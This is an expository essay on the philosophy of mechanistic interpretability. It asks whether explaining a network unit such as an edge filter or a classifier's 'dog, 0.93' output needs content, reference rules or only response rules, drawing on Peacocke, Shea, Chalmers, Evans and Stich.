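# Whether explaining a neural network's internal features requires content or only reference rules

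## What is being explained, and three ways to explain it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what trained neural networks do in terms of their internal representations and computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts that much of the early work examined networks one unit at a time and found units whose activity corresponded to visual concepts people recognise. Researchers report such findings by saying that a unit "detects curves" or "represents airplanes".

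Verbs such as "detects" come from descriptions of minds, and it is unclear how much of their usual meaning they keep here. Someone who says that a unit detects curves may mean only that curves activate it. They may mean that the unit stands for curves, roughly as a word stands for a thing. Or they may mean that the unit represents the image as containing a curve, whether or not it does. The choice of meaning affects what evidence would count against the explanation and what kind of system it could be true of.

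### Units, weights and one small filter

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs one number. That number is the unit's activation. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the products. In the vision networks discussed here, it then replaces any negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"). In the first layer the inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and in later layers they are the activations of the previous layer.

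Take a filter of nine weights, in three rows that each read (−1, 0, 1), and lay it over a patch of nine pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. If every row of the patch reads (0, 0, 1), dark on the left and light on the right, each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and the total is 3. On a uniform patch the left and right columns cancel, and the total is 0. On the reversed patch, with rows (1, 0, 0), the total is −3, which the cut-off turns into 0. In general, if R is the sum of the right-hand column and L the sum of the left-hand column,

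activation = max(0, R − L).

The formula also covers patches that nobody had in mind when choosing the weights. For example, a patch that is black except for one white pixel in the top right corner gives an activation of 1, while a faint but complete edge, with rows (0, 0, 0.2), gives only 0.6.

A convolutional network applies the same nine weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations, one for each position. (*Dive into Deep Learning* notes that the operation is strictly a cross-correlation, though it is still called convolution.) On an image five pixels wide in which every row reads (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), the filter fits at three positions across and gives 0, 3 and 3. One edge activates it at two neighbouring positions, so an activation's position locates the edge only roughly.

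Engineers seldom choose such weights by hand. Training runs the network on examples, usually with the right answers attached, and repeatedly changes each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This is called gradient descent. In *Readings*, a set of course notes on convolutional networks, Weinman describes the whole process as "fitting" a function to example data.

The filter above is a standard hand-designed tool in image processing, but training produces similar filters. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, sorts the first 1,056 units of an image classifier called InceptionV1 into families. Most units in its first layer are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which are striped patterns of weights that respond to edges at a particular angle. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs.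 The opposite of the filter above would have rows (1, 0, −1), and would give 3 on the reversed patch and 0 on the original one. A unit in the next layer that adds the two activations would respond to a vertical edge whichever side is light, and some units in InceptionV1's second layer work in much this way. According to the overview, gradient descent creates features only if they are useful to features in later layers.

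### What the word "feature" names

In that last remark, "features" are parts of the network. Interpretability researchers also use the word for things in the image, sometimes within a single paper. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a post titled *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* One is *Zoom In* (2020), the essay in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out the programme of studying networks unit by unit. They write that "Features are connected by weights", which can be true only of parts of a network, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are things in the image. Elhage and colleagues, in a 2022 paper, mostly use "features" for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but at one point they call curve detectors, which are parts of the network, a feature.

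Williams's remedy is to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content, as philosophers already do for brains and maps. The vehicle is what does the representing, such as the lines on a map, the firing of certain neurons, or the activation of a unit. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as the terrain or the presence of a predator. For the small filter, the vehicle is an activation of 3 at some position in the grid, and the content, if it has one, concerns an edge.

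In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) tighten both definitions. They say that a vehicle must have the *function* of encoding content, and that content is the external condition, relevant to the system's task, that makes sense of the causal interactions between vehicles. They also argue that the distinction separates two lines of research. One studies content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things (an example from Williams's post). The other studies vehicles, such as whether a single unit or a pattern across many units does the representing. Answering one kind of question does not answer the other. For example, a researcher may know exactly which nine weights produced the 3 but not whether it stands for a step in pixel values or for the boundary of an object in front of the camera.

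The field has not settled on one usage since. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that "feature" may refer to, including single neurons and directions (weighted combinations of neurons). All four are internal parts that a researcher can intervene on. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reserves "feature" for a pattern in the input. It uses "feature vector" for the direction and strength with which a layer encodes the pattern, and "feature activation" for a number measuring how strongly the pattern is present in a particular input. In the filter example, "feature" therefore refers to the unit under the first usage and to the edge under the second. The second usage is tidier, but it assumes that every vehicle worth naming encodes some pattern, which is part of what philosophers dispute.

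### One activation, three explanations

Suppose the patch has rows (0, 0, 1) and the unit's activation is 3. A *response rule* explains this by the condition under which the unit becomes active. The unit outputs R − L whenever that number is positive, and here R exceeds L by 3. The rule predicts the activation for every possible patch, including patches no camera will produce, without using the word "edge". For a unit in a later layer, the rule may use earlier activations instead of pixels.

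Some of the field's definitions require no more than this. The glossary of Olah and colleagues defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which fits any unit, and a *meaningful* feature as one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. Neither definition mentions representing. Yet the same essay notes that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates highly with an object. A response rule alone does not supply that language. It could list every pattern of fur that activates a unit and still leave open whether the unit is a fur detector or a dog detector, since most of that fur may be on dogs in photographs.

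A *reference rule* gives the condition a thing must meet for a unit to refer to it. For the filter, the rule might be that an activation at a given position refers to a dark-to-light edge at that position. The term comes from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's theory of human concepts. According to a review of his *Truly Understood* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory holds that a rule of reference makes each concept the concept it is. Peacocke was writing about thinkers, and the publication list in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) contains no title on artificial neural networks. The rule for the filter is an extension of his idea that he did not make himself.

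The most similar published proposal is in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever. They adapt a theory of how human thoughts come to refer to objects. They ask which relation between an AI system and an object would give an interpreter the most knowledge if that relation fixed the reference. They expect the answer to differ between systems and often to involve how the system was trained. Their proposal is about what fixes reference, which the rule for the filter doesn't cover.

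Reference rules and response rules do not correspond one to one. Doubling the weights in the middle row, to (−2, 0, 2), changes the response rule, and the edge patch now gives 4, but this doesn't require us to say that the unit refers to something new. The response rule max(0, R − L) is also compatible with the unit referring to a step in brightness within the image, to an object's boundary in the scene, or to nothing at all, so stating a reference rule adds something to the arithmetic.

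A *content explanation* adds that the unit represents *that there is* a dark-to-light edge here, and uses this to explain what the network does next. Such a state has a correctness condition, because it is right or wrong depending on whether there is an edge at that position. Williams and colleagues hold that explaining a network by its features is already representational, because it explains the system's behaviour by internal components whose function is to carry information about things outside it. The philosopher Frances Egan would grant that such talk is useful but treat content as a gloss on a mathematical description.

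The three explanations treat the patch with the single white pixel differently. Under the response rule, nothing is odd about it, since R − L and the activation are both 1. Under the reference rule, the unit is active but has no edge to refer to, so it resembles a name without a bearer, which is not in itself false. Only the content explanation implies that the unit has made an error, and that claim needs a separate argument about what could make it true of a set of nine weights.

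Explaining a network without any content is different from explaining it with reference rules only, although both can seem like the modest option. To say that a unit refers to something is to say what the unit is about. Williams and colleagues count objects and properties as content, as well as whole propositions, so a unit that refers to edges has content in their sense. In a narrower sense, content represents the world as being a certain way, and the world may not be that way. A reference rule alone does not supply this kind of content, because "edge" is neither true nor false until someone adds that there is one. A researcher who keeps only reference rules gives up correctness and error at the level of the single unit, but still has to explain why the unit refers to edges and not to differences between columns of pixels. A researcher who drops reference too doesn't have to explain this,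 and is left with max(0, R − L) and whatever a description of the later layers can add in the same style.

### Representing an edge and believing that there is one

None of the three explanations implies that anything believes there is an edge. Philosophers distinguish a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it. Williams and colleagues give the example that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire. Similarly, a person could believe or merely suppose that there is an edge here, and the same proposition could also be the content of a state that is not anyone's attitude.

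Cognitive scientists have long attributed some capacities to parts of the mind rather than to the whole person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model of working memory, in which one component, the phonological loop, stores and rehearses speech-like sounds while a person does mental arithmetic or follows directions. Assigning these tasks to the loop does not imply that the loop has beliefs about the sounds or that the person has beliefs about the loop.

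Believing something involves judging it to be true, and a judgement responds to reasons and can be withdrawn. Someone who judges that a white speck in a photograph is a distant lamp will give up that judgement on learning that there was dust on the lens. But the filter's activation depends only on the pixels, so it stays at 1 regardless of what anyone learns about the lens.

Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models, taken as whole systems, have beliefs. They report an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if the system uses it, meaning that the state drives behaviour in a way that suits its content. Researchers can test for use through ablation, switching off part of a network and observing how the output changes. An edge filter can easily meet the causal half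 of Levinstein and Herrmann's requirement, since switching it off will alter the output wherever later layers depend on it. Judgement therefore requires more than affecting later processing.

The claim that a unit detects edges raises two questions. Does the explanation need content, with a correctness condition, or would a reference rule, or even a bare response rule, explain as much? And does it need a system that judges? Answering one question may not settle the other. A philosopher might hold that the filter's states can be correct or incorrect even though nothing in the network judges anything. Giving up content would not by itself remove the need for a judge either, because the reference rules that Peacocke described belong to concepts, and he ties concepts to what a thinker has reason to conclude.

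## A human concept compared with an image classifier's label

Peacocke has explained the connection between concepts and reasons in two ways. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he began with the judgements a thinker must be willing to make in order to have a concept, and derived the concept's reference from them. In *Truly Understood* (2008), he began with the rule that fixes the reference, and used it to explain which judgements a thinker has reason to make. Only the later approach could perhaps be applied to a neural network that makes no judgements, because the earlier one needs judgements to start from.

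### From judgements to reference

A concept, in Peacocke's sense, is a component of a thought, much as a word is a component of a sentence. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, uses a test from the logician Gottlob Frege to tell concepts apart. Two concepts differ if someone could rationally judge a thought containing one of them without judging the thought that results from replacing it with the other. For example, a visitor can rationally judge that a floor plan is square without judging that it is a regular diamond, because she has not noticed that these are the same shape.

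*Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (Ludwig 1994), a critical notice of Peacocke's 1992 book, explains how Peacocke identifies a particular concept. Peacocke assumes that there is nothing more to a concept than what it takes to have thoughts containing it. He therefore identifies a concept F by its *possession condition*, as the one concept C that a thinker has if and only if she meets condition A(C). To avoid a circle, the condition must not credit her with thoughts that contain F, but it may mention the things F refers to. The condition for *red* can mention the red things a thinker sees and how she is disposed to respond to them, but not her beliefs that they are red.

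Conjunction is the clearest case. On Peacocke's account, a thinker has the concept *and* if, for some C, she finds three patterns of inference "primitively compelling" because of their form: from p and q to p C q, from p C q to p, and from p C q to q. This means that she finds them compelling without having derived them from other premises and without needing to treat their correctness as answerable to anything else. Peacocke then assigns to C the truth function that makes all three patterns preserve truth. If p and q are both true, p C q must be true for the first pattern to preserve truth. If either is false, p C q must be false, or the second or third pattern would lead from a truth to a falsehood. Only the truth table for "and" meets these conditions, so the inferences the thinker finds compelling determine what her concept refers to.

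### From reference to judgements

By 2008 Peacocke held that a concept's reference rule comes first, and he called it the *fundamental* reference rule. According to D. Gene Witmer's review of Peacocke's book *Truly Understood* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this rule and facts about the world are together meant to explain the concept's *norms* (which judgements containing it are rational). Peacocke admits that it is hard to see how something "as apparently austere as a rule of reference" could explain a rich set of norms, and much of the book consists of worked cases.

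The longest example concerns the first-person concept, which English speakers express with "I". Roughly, the rule is that in any thought this concept refers to whoever is thinking that thought. Ludwig had earlier used two thoughts that show what such a rule might explain. His thought *I think* gives him a reason to accept it just by containing the first-person concept, while *Ludwig thinks* does not. By the rule, "I" refers to the person having the thought, and that person is thinking, so *I think* cannot be false. Anyone who grasps the rule can see this without knowing her own name. *Ludwig thinks* is also true whenever Ludwig thinks it, but an amnesiac Ludwig could not tell that it was about him.

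On Peacocke's account of the observational concept *oval*, someone who has the concept knows, perhaps only tacitly, that being oval is having the same shape as things of *this* sort, where "this sort" draws on her ability to recognise oval things by sight. Because the concept involves sameness of shape, it also applies to things she can't see. A plate inside a closed cupboard can be oval, and she has a reason to judge that it is if a tracing of its rim matches an oval dish. If a plate looks oval in a mirror and she then learns that the mirror stretches things, she loses her reason to judge it oval, because looking oval in that mirror is poor evidence of having the same shape as oval things. Neither conclusion would follow from a rule that mentioned only how things look to her.

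He treats *pain* similarly. For another person to be in pain is for her to be a subject, as I am, and in the same state I am in when I am in pain. A thinker can therefore grasp the concept from her own case and still apply it to others.

### Ludwig's and Witmer's objections

Ludwig doubts that the method for "and" extends much further. It would work in general only if a single assignment of referents to a thinker's concepts could make her out to be rational, which he finds extremely implausible. He also objects to the notion of the primitively compelling. A thinker who finds an inference compelling because of its form presumably recognises the form, and that already requires concepts. Peacocke also seems to need the notion in two senses. It must imply that the inference is valid if it is to fix the right referent, but it must describe only the thinker's psychology if it is to explain norms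 in terms acceptable to natural science. In the second sense, Ludwig sees no reason why the inferences she finds compelling should be rational.

Peacocke (1994) replied to Ludwig in *Rationality, Norms and the Primitively Compelling*, in the same issue of *Mind & Language*. In *Truly Understood*, he later dropped the ban on circular possession conditions, the part of the project that Ludwig had thought least likely to succeed. His reason was different from Ludwig's. He had come to believe that understanding a concept involves tacit knowledge whose content includes that concept. He argued that a circular condition can still make a claim we can assess. We can use our own mastery of the concept to work out what someone with that knowledge would be rational to think, given certain information, and compare this with what the account implies.

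Witmer thinks this defence is correct but understates the change. If having a concept requires tacit knowledge of its reference rule, and nobody could have that knowledge without the concept, then the knowledge is necessary and sufficient for having the concept. Any further possession condition seems to add nothing. Peacocke can still explain why having a concept has various consequences, but he no longer explains what having it consists in. The account of *pain* raises a similar problem. "Same state" has to mean "same *conscious* state", and Witmer asks why, if Peacocke may take that notion for granted, he may not take *pain* itself for granted.

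Witmer also worries about what the thinker has to know. Peacocke says that her knowledge need not be about reference or truth. But he also distinguishes what makes something the reference of a concept from what it takes for something to be oval, and knowing the former seems to be knowledge about concepts. That is a lot to require of a child who can recognise ovals. Peacocke's list of publications up to August 2026 includes the reply to Ludwig but no reply to Witmer.

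The circularity objection is especially strong for artificial systems. Researchers could check a network against a possession condition that said what it takes to have a concept, but not against one that already assumes the thinker knows the rule. Peacocke suggests that psychology might discover states, below the level of the whole person, that realise this knowledge. But as Witmer observes, this would only tell us which states realise a grasp of the concept, not what it takes to have it.

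### Whether content is anything beyond the rule

In a passage that Witmer quotes, Peacocke writes that the fundamental condition for being a concept's reference "is what makes the concept the concept it is". On his view, then, a reference rule needs no content added to it. Content does go beyond *reference*, since *square* and *regular diamond* refer to one shape under two rules. A single concept is only part of a complete content such as *that plate is oval*, whose correctness condition follows from the rules for its components and the way they combine. Witmer adds that possession conditions also help to individuate concepts for Peacocke, but the rule is supposed to explain those conditions, among other things. So a researcher who wants to explain a unit by a reference rule *instead of* content cannot cite Peacocke in support, because on his view she has already credited the unit with a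 component of content.

Peacocke's chapter "Two Kinds of Explanation and Their Significance" complicates this. Vuletić and Beck summarise its main example in *Empirical Reason and Sensory Experience*, the 2024 volume that contains the chapter. A person turns by 30 degrees and updates her sense of where the things around her lie. One could explain the update by content, saying that her brain represents the angle of the turn and uses it in a computation on what she perceived before. One could also explain it by citing only vehicles. Some magnitude in her brain changes gradually as her body turns, and a law of the relevant science connects that change with her new state, although that state still represents where things are. Peacocke thinks the evidence often favours the second kind of explanation.

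The formula max(0, R − L) explains the edge filter's activation in much the same way, by magnitudes and a law. If Peacocke is right about the turning person, a state may have content even when an explanation that does not rely on content succeeds.

The chapter also makes content less dependent on judgement. In 2001 Peacocke argued that perception has a kind of content distinct from the conceptual content of judgements. He now proposes a single kind for both, with fundamental reference rules individuating its components, and he holds that the perceptions of non-human animals can share these components. A reference rule therefore no longer requires a subject who judges, and an animal that never judges anything could be in a state governed by the same rule as a person's concept *square*. According to Vuletić and Beck, John McDowell does not accept that the perceptions we share with animals are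 the ones that make our judgements reasonable, and Sonia Sedivy argues that Peacocke's rules restrict too narrowly what animals can see.

### What "dog, 0.93" lacks

Applying the account to an image classifier means extending it to a case that neither Peacocke nor these critics discuss. Suppose a classifier with only three labels, *dog*, *cat* and *train*, receives a photograph of a dog. Its last layer computes a score z for each label, say 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0.3 for train. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

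output for dog = exp(z_dog) / (exp(z_dog) + exp(z_cat) + exp(z_train)).

With these scores the output is 54.6 / 58.7, or about 0.93, which leaves 0.05 for cat and 0.02 for train.

Someone who judges that the photograph shows a dog may have reasons, such as the shape of the muzzle or the lead around the neck. The muzzle may also raise the classifier's dog score, so some causes of its output are things a person would count as reasons. But a person can ask whether they are good reasons. If she learns that the photographer works at a wax museum, she can disregard the muzzle, while the network still applies the same weights to it.

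Part of Peacocke's definition of "primitively compelling" fits the network surprisingly well. The network does not derive the step from pixels to *dog* from any further premise or treat it as answerable to anything else. But it does not seem to find the step *compelling*, and Ludwig complained that Peacocke explains only the word "primitively". Presumably a thinker who finds a step compelling could at least consider it and hold back, whereas in the network the step happens automatically. The problem is not that the network is a physical mechanism, since a physical system could be subject to the norms of judgement if Papineau (1999) is right that they raise no special problem for naturalism.

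Like the edge filter, the classifier also cannot withdraw a judgement. A person who hears that the animal is made of wax gives up her judgement that it is a dog, along with anything she concluded from it, such as that someone ought to feed it, but the classifier will output 0.93 again for the same pixels. Engineers could retrain it on this photograph with a different label, but this would also change how it responds to other photographs. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, points out that such a network stores what it has learnt in the same weights it uses to compute, so further training always risks destroying what it learnt earlier.

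Softmax also gives the classifier no way to suspend judgement, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. If a photograph of a chair produced scores of −6, −9 and −9.7, the output for dog would again be 0.93, despite the low scores. Even outputs of one third each would add up to certainty that the photograph shows a dog, a cat or a train. An engineer could make the program return no label when the highest output is below, say, 0.9, but it would still label the chair a dog. The threshold also only gives the program one more response to certain inputs, whereas a person suspends judgement because she thinks her evidence is insufficient, and she may look for more.

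Finally, to judge something is to take it to be true. The nearest thing to this in a classifier is its training, which usually measures error by the negative logarithm of the output for the label given to the photograph. For the photograph above, the error is about 0.07 if its label is *dog* and about 3.07 if its label is *cat*. Reducing this error over many photographs makes the outputs more accurate, but only as far as the labels are correct. If the people who prepared the photographs had labelled every wolf *dog*, training would have pushed the network towards the same mistake. After training, nothing in the network measures the error.

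The 1992 account identifies a concept by the judgements and inferences of the thinker who has it, so it does not apply to a classifier that makes no judgements. Frege's test depends on what someone could rationally judge, so we also cannot use it to determine whether the classifier's output corresponds to *dog*, *domestic canine* or *animal that people call a dog*.

We can still state a reference rule for the classifier's label by saying that the output refers to dogs and is correct if and only if there is a dog in the photograph. But this rule depends largely on the English meaning of "dog", since the engineers attached that word to one of the output units and users read it in the ordinary way. In Peacocke's account, a reference rule explains what a thinker has reason to judge, but here users can apply it only to decide when to count an output as a mistake.

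In Peacocke's scheme, the classifier's output resembles a perception more than a judgement. In his 2001 paper, he held that a perception can be correct or incorrect, that creatures without concepts can have perceptions with some of the same content as ours, and that a perception can make a judgement rational without being a judgement. Someone who reads "dog, 0.93" and judges that the photograph shows a dog uses the output somewhat as she would use a perception. She could use a thermometer the same way, and Peacocke was writing about conscious experience, so the resemblance doesn't make the classifier a perceiver. But someone who accepts his view cannot deny that the classifier has content merely because it makes no judgements.

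### Steps that depend on their content and steps that do not

Shea's distinction between *content-specific* and *non-content-specific* steps in a computation helps us say more exactly what a classifier lacks. He calls a step faithful to content if true inputs lead to outputs that are true, or at least likely to be. A content-specific step is faithful only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. The step from certain patterns of pixels to the label *train* is content-specific. It works because those patterns tend to come from pictures of trains, and we can't use them to work out which patterns should lead to *cherry*. The inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies" is non-content-specific because it would work in the same way for robins.

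In Shea's view, human concepts are so useful because they take part in both content-specific steps of thought and steps that follow a general pattern of inference. The step from seeing certain shapes and colours to thinking *that's a cat* is content-specific. So is the step from *Fido is a dog* to *Fido barks*, if someone has learned from experience to make it directly. That person can also reach *Fido barks* from the premise that all dogs bark, using a pattern of inference that would work equally well for concluding that a meerkat is skittish. The same representation of dogs has to be used in both inferences about Fido.

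Shea says it is an empirical question whether the steps inside a classifier are content-specific. He cites an analysis by Güçlü and van Gerven that suggests they often are. In the network they studied, successive layers transformed edges and blobs into contours and textures, and these into parts of objects, with different arrangements of edges leading to different shapes. Shea's claim concerns patterns of activation across a whole layer. The network may treat one such pattern quite differently from another, even though a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position and the same arithmetic in every unit. Because his claim is about whole layers, his account does not settle whether any single unit has content.

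Peacocke's possession condition for *and* requires non-content-specific steps, because the thinker must respond to the form of the inference, whatever p and q are. A network that made only content-specific steps could not satisfy it, however many particular conjunctions it handled correctly. It might come closer to satisfying the condition for *red*, which partly connects the concept with what the thinker sees. So a classifier has a counterpart to the part of the concept *dog* that leads from appearances to a category, but not to the part that lets people think that all dogs bark or that this is not a dog.

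Adding non-content-specific steps to a classifier would not be enough for judgement. Ordinary computer programs apply general rules, yet few people would say that a spreadsheet judges its totals to be correct. The distinction between content-specific and non-content-specific steps also doesn't prove that classifiers have content, because Shea already assumes they do when he defines a content-specific step by what its input and output represent.

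### Propositional attitudes in AI systems

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability researchers should look for propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of belief, as well as for concepts. The concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active in a system that represents *don't kill humans*, so researchers also need to know which proposition the system represents and whether it believes that proposition or has it as a goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, a log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

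Chalmers uses "judgement" to mean roughly a belief that is active at the moment rather than stored for later use, so his judgements need not answer to reasons in the way described above. He also allows for "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. By this standard, the classifier's output "dog, 0.93" easily qualifies as a credence of 0.93 that the photograph shows a dog.

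It is less clear what this attribution would explain. Chalmers considers the objection that one could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm, without mentioning attitudes. He accepts that such an explanation may be possible and may often predict better, but replies that it would be hard for people to follow, would not show them *why* the system acted, and would miss generalisations. This is a good reply for the chess program, where one goal and a few judgements make sense of moves in countless positions. The classifier's supposed credence does not combine with any goal or other belief, and it predicts only the output from which we inferred it.

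There is much more for such explanations to cover in a language model, whose outputs include whole sentences, with negations and conditionals. Researchers have looked inside models for states that correspond to the propositions these sentences express. Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. They located activity in a middle layer that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they altered that layer so that the model produced "Rome", it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. A single change thus affected several outputs in ways that fit the same false proposition. However, the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower when given an input about a tower in Rome. In later work, Feng and colleagues decoded from a model's activations which people and countries a text mentioned and who lived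 where. A classifier's outputs for *dog* and *train* do not combine into propositions like these.

Language models also respond to something like reasons. If a model recommends feeding an animal in a photograph and the user explains that the animal is made of wax, the model can take the recommendation back, and its later text will usually fit the correction. The model may be withdrawing a judgement, or it may only be producing the kind of text that tends to follow a correction. Chalmers calls it tricky to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world.

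The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a difficulty that goes back to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. If we attribute to a system whichever beliefs and goals make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets may fit equally well, even if we assume that the system is ideally rational. In that case there is no unique log to recover, and what a thought-logging system produces will depend partly on its designers' choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this way of attributing beliefs and goals or find stricter constraints. Chalmers has some room to resist, because he allows facts about a system's algorithm and environment, while Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on. Chalmers also expects theories of content to consider both what information a state carries and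 how the system uses it. But he concedes that nobody has a complete theory of this kind, and that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate.

Even a classifier's output "dog, 0.93" is ambiguous between a credence of 0.93 that the photograph shows a dog and a credence of 0.93 that people would label it *dog*. The information in the output fits both readings, because dogs and the label *dog* nearly always went together in the training photographs. We cannot tell from how the output is used either, because nothing in the classifier happens as a result of it. With a language model, researchers can at least ask whether a wolf that everyone calls a dog is a dog, and check whether the answer is consistent with the model's other outputs and behavior.

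If a person stops judging that an animal is a dog when she learns that it is a wolf, even though everyone around her still calls it a dog, this is good evidence that her concept refers to dogs and not to whatever people call dogs. A plain classifier never retracts a label, so the evidence for its reference rule has to come from elsewhere, such as its training or how people use its output.

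## Reference rules without beliefs in a language of one hundred sentences

How people acquire and lose an ability can also be evidence for a reference rule. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued this in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using an imaginary language small enough to write out in full. Its speakers judge what sentences mean, but Evans denied that they believe the rules that lead them to these judgements. If he was right, a reference rule can help explain what a person does without being one of her beliefs. It is then reasonable to ask whether such a rule could explain anything about a network that has no beliefs.

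### Two theories of the same hundred meanings

The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. Suppose a names John and b names Harry, and F is true of bald people and G of happy ones. Then Fa means John is bald, and Gb means Harry is happy.

In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) compares two theories that give the condition under which each sentence is true in a language of 100 sentences. The *list theory* has 100 axioms, one per sentence, such as "Fa is true if and only if John is bald". The *compositional theory* has 21. Ten give the reference of a name ("a refers to John"), and ten give the condition for a predicate to be true of something ("F is true of a thing if and only if it is bald"). The remaining axiom is that a sentence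 is true if and only if its predicate is true of what its name refers to. So Fa is true if and only if F is true of what a refers to. Since a refers to John, and F is true of a thing if and only if it is bald, Fa is true if and only if John is bald. The conditions for the other 99 sentences can be derived the same way, so the two theories agree about every sentence.

The compositional theory has fewer axioms, but it needs the notion of reference, while the list theory needs only truth. According to J. Robert G. Williams's *Davidson on reference*, someone who wants to use as few notions as possible does not need reference to explain how a small toy language could be learnt in principle. Nobody could learn English from a list, because it has unlimited sentences, but a patient student could memorise a hundred. Whether a particular speaker relies on reference rules is therefore a further fact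 about her, which cannot be worked out from the meanings of her sentences.

### Learning and loss

Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of a theory consists of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. He used "disposition" in what he called a "full-blooded" sense, to mean an underlying state that causes the speaker's responses. She has 100 such states if she tacitly knows the list theory and 20, one for each word, if she tacitly knows the compositional theory. Two of those 20 states help cause her response to any given sentence, and each state helps cause her responses to ten sentences.

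This difference has observable consequences. Suppose a teacher explains to a student all ten sentences containing F and all ten containing a. That makes 19 sentences, since Fa is in both groups, and together they include every word in the language. The student should understand the other 81 sentences the first time she hears them if she has formed a state for each word, but none of them if she has only memorised sentences.

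Similarly, a speaker who forgets the name a, perhaps after a brain injury, should lose Fa, Ga, Ha and the other seven sentences that contain it, and keep the other 90. If her knowledge were a list and she lost ten items at random, this pattern would be very unlikely, because there are about 17.3 trillion ways to lose ten sentences out of a hundred, and all ten share a word in only 20 of them. Wright agrees that such data would be highly significant, but he remarks that philosophers who constructed theories of meaning had mostly not used any.

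A third theory, the *merged theory*, builds the rule of combination into each predicate's axiom, so that the axiom for F becomes "F with any name is true if and only if what the name refers to is bald". It has 20 axioms and predicts the same patterns of learning and loss as the compositional theory, so those patterns can't distinguish the two. The philosopher Martin Davies asked in the title of a 1987 paper whether a "five per cent difference" could matter. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts that he thought the way speakers *revise* their understanding could distinguish the theories. Suppose everyone starts using the sentences to talk about yesterday, so that Fa now means that John was bald yesterday. A speaker with a single rule of combination could notice the change in a few sentences containing F and apply it to all hundred. A speaker with merged rules would have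 to revise the rule for each predicate, and sentences containing F would give her no reason to revise the rule for G.

Wright noticed that Evans mentions only 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. Evans defines tacit knowledge that a refers to John as a disposition to judge sentences. Whenever the speaker hears a combined with a predicate and tacitly knows what that predicate is true of, she will judge the sentence true if and only if John has the property in question. Anyone with this disposition already knows how to combine names with predicates, so the axiom for combining them has no further disposition to describe. Evans also defines knowledge of names in terms of knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright grants that this matches how we ordinarily think of understanding a word, but he would like dispositions to be described more independently.

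### Why Evans and Stich deny that these states are beliefs

Evans compares the speaker with a rat that has learnt to avoid a poisonous food. As Wright explains in presenting the argument, a person who believes the food is poisonous could use that belief in many ways. She could keep the food away from her family, feed it to an enemy, or eat a little more of it each day to build up resistance. What she does depends on her other beliefs and on what she wants. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food once made it ill and that it now avoids the food.

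Evans thinks a speaker's grasp of the axiom for a resembles the rat's state. She uses it only to understand and produce sentences containing a. In a passage quoted in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, he calls such a state "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs" and says she need not possess the concepts we use to describe it. A child could be in the state without any concept of reference. The speaker's knowledge of whole sentences is different, because she can use what she knows about the meaning of Fa to tell a lie or keep a secret. Wright finds no answer when he asks what desire could lead a speaker to use the axiom as she does, or what else she might do with it if she wanted something different.

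Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls states *subdoxastic* if they help to cause beliefs without being beliefs. In his view, people can normally become conscious of their beliefs and report them, and they can combine almost any belief with others to infer new ones. Subdoxastic states have neither property. Suppose a speaker's language system stores a grammatical rule r, and she comes to believe that if r is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who *believes* r would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the speaker will not, because her stored rule is unavailable for that inference.

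Another of Stich's examples comes from vision. Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye, with part of one copy shifted sideways. The shifted part appeared to lie in front of the rest or behind it. Some state in the visual system presumably records how far the dots are shifted between the two copies, but viewers cannot report the size of the shift. The state leads only to a narrow range of beliefs, mostly about apparent depth.

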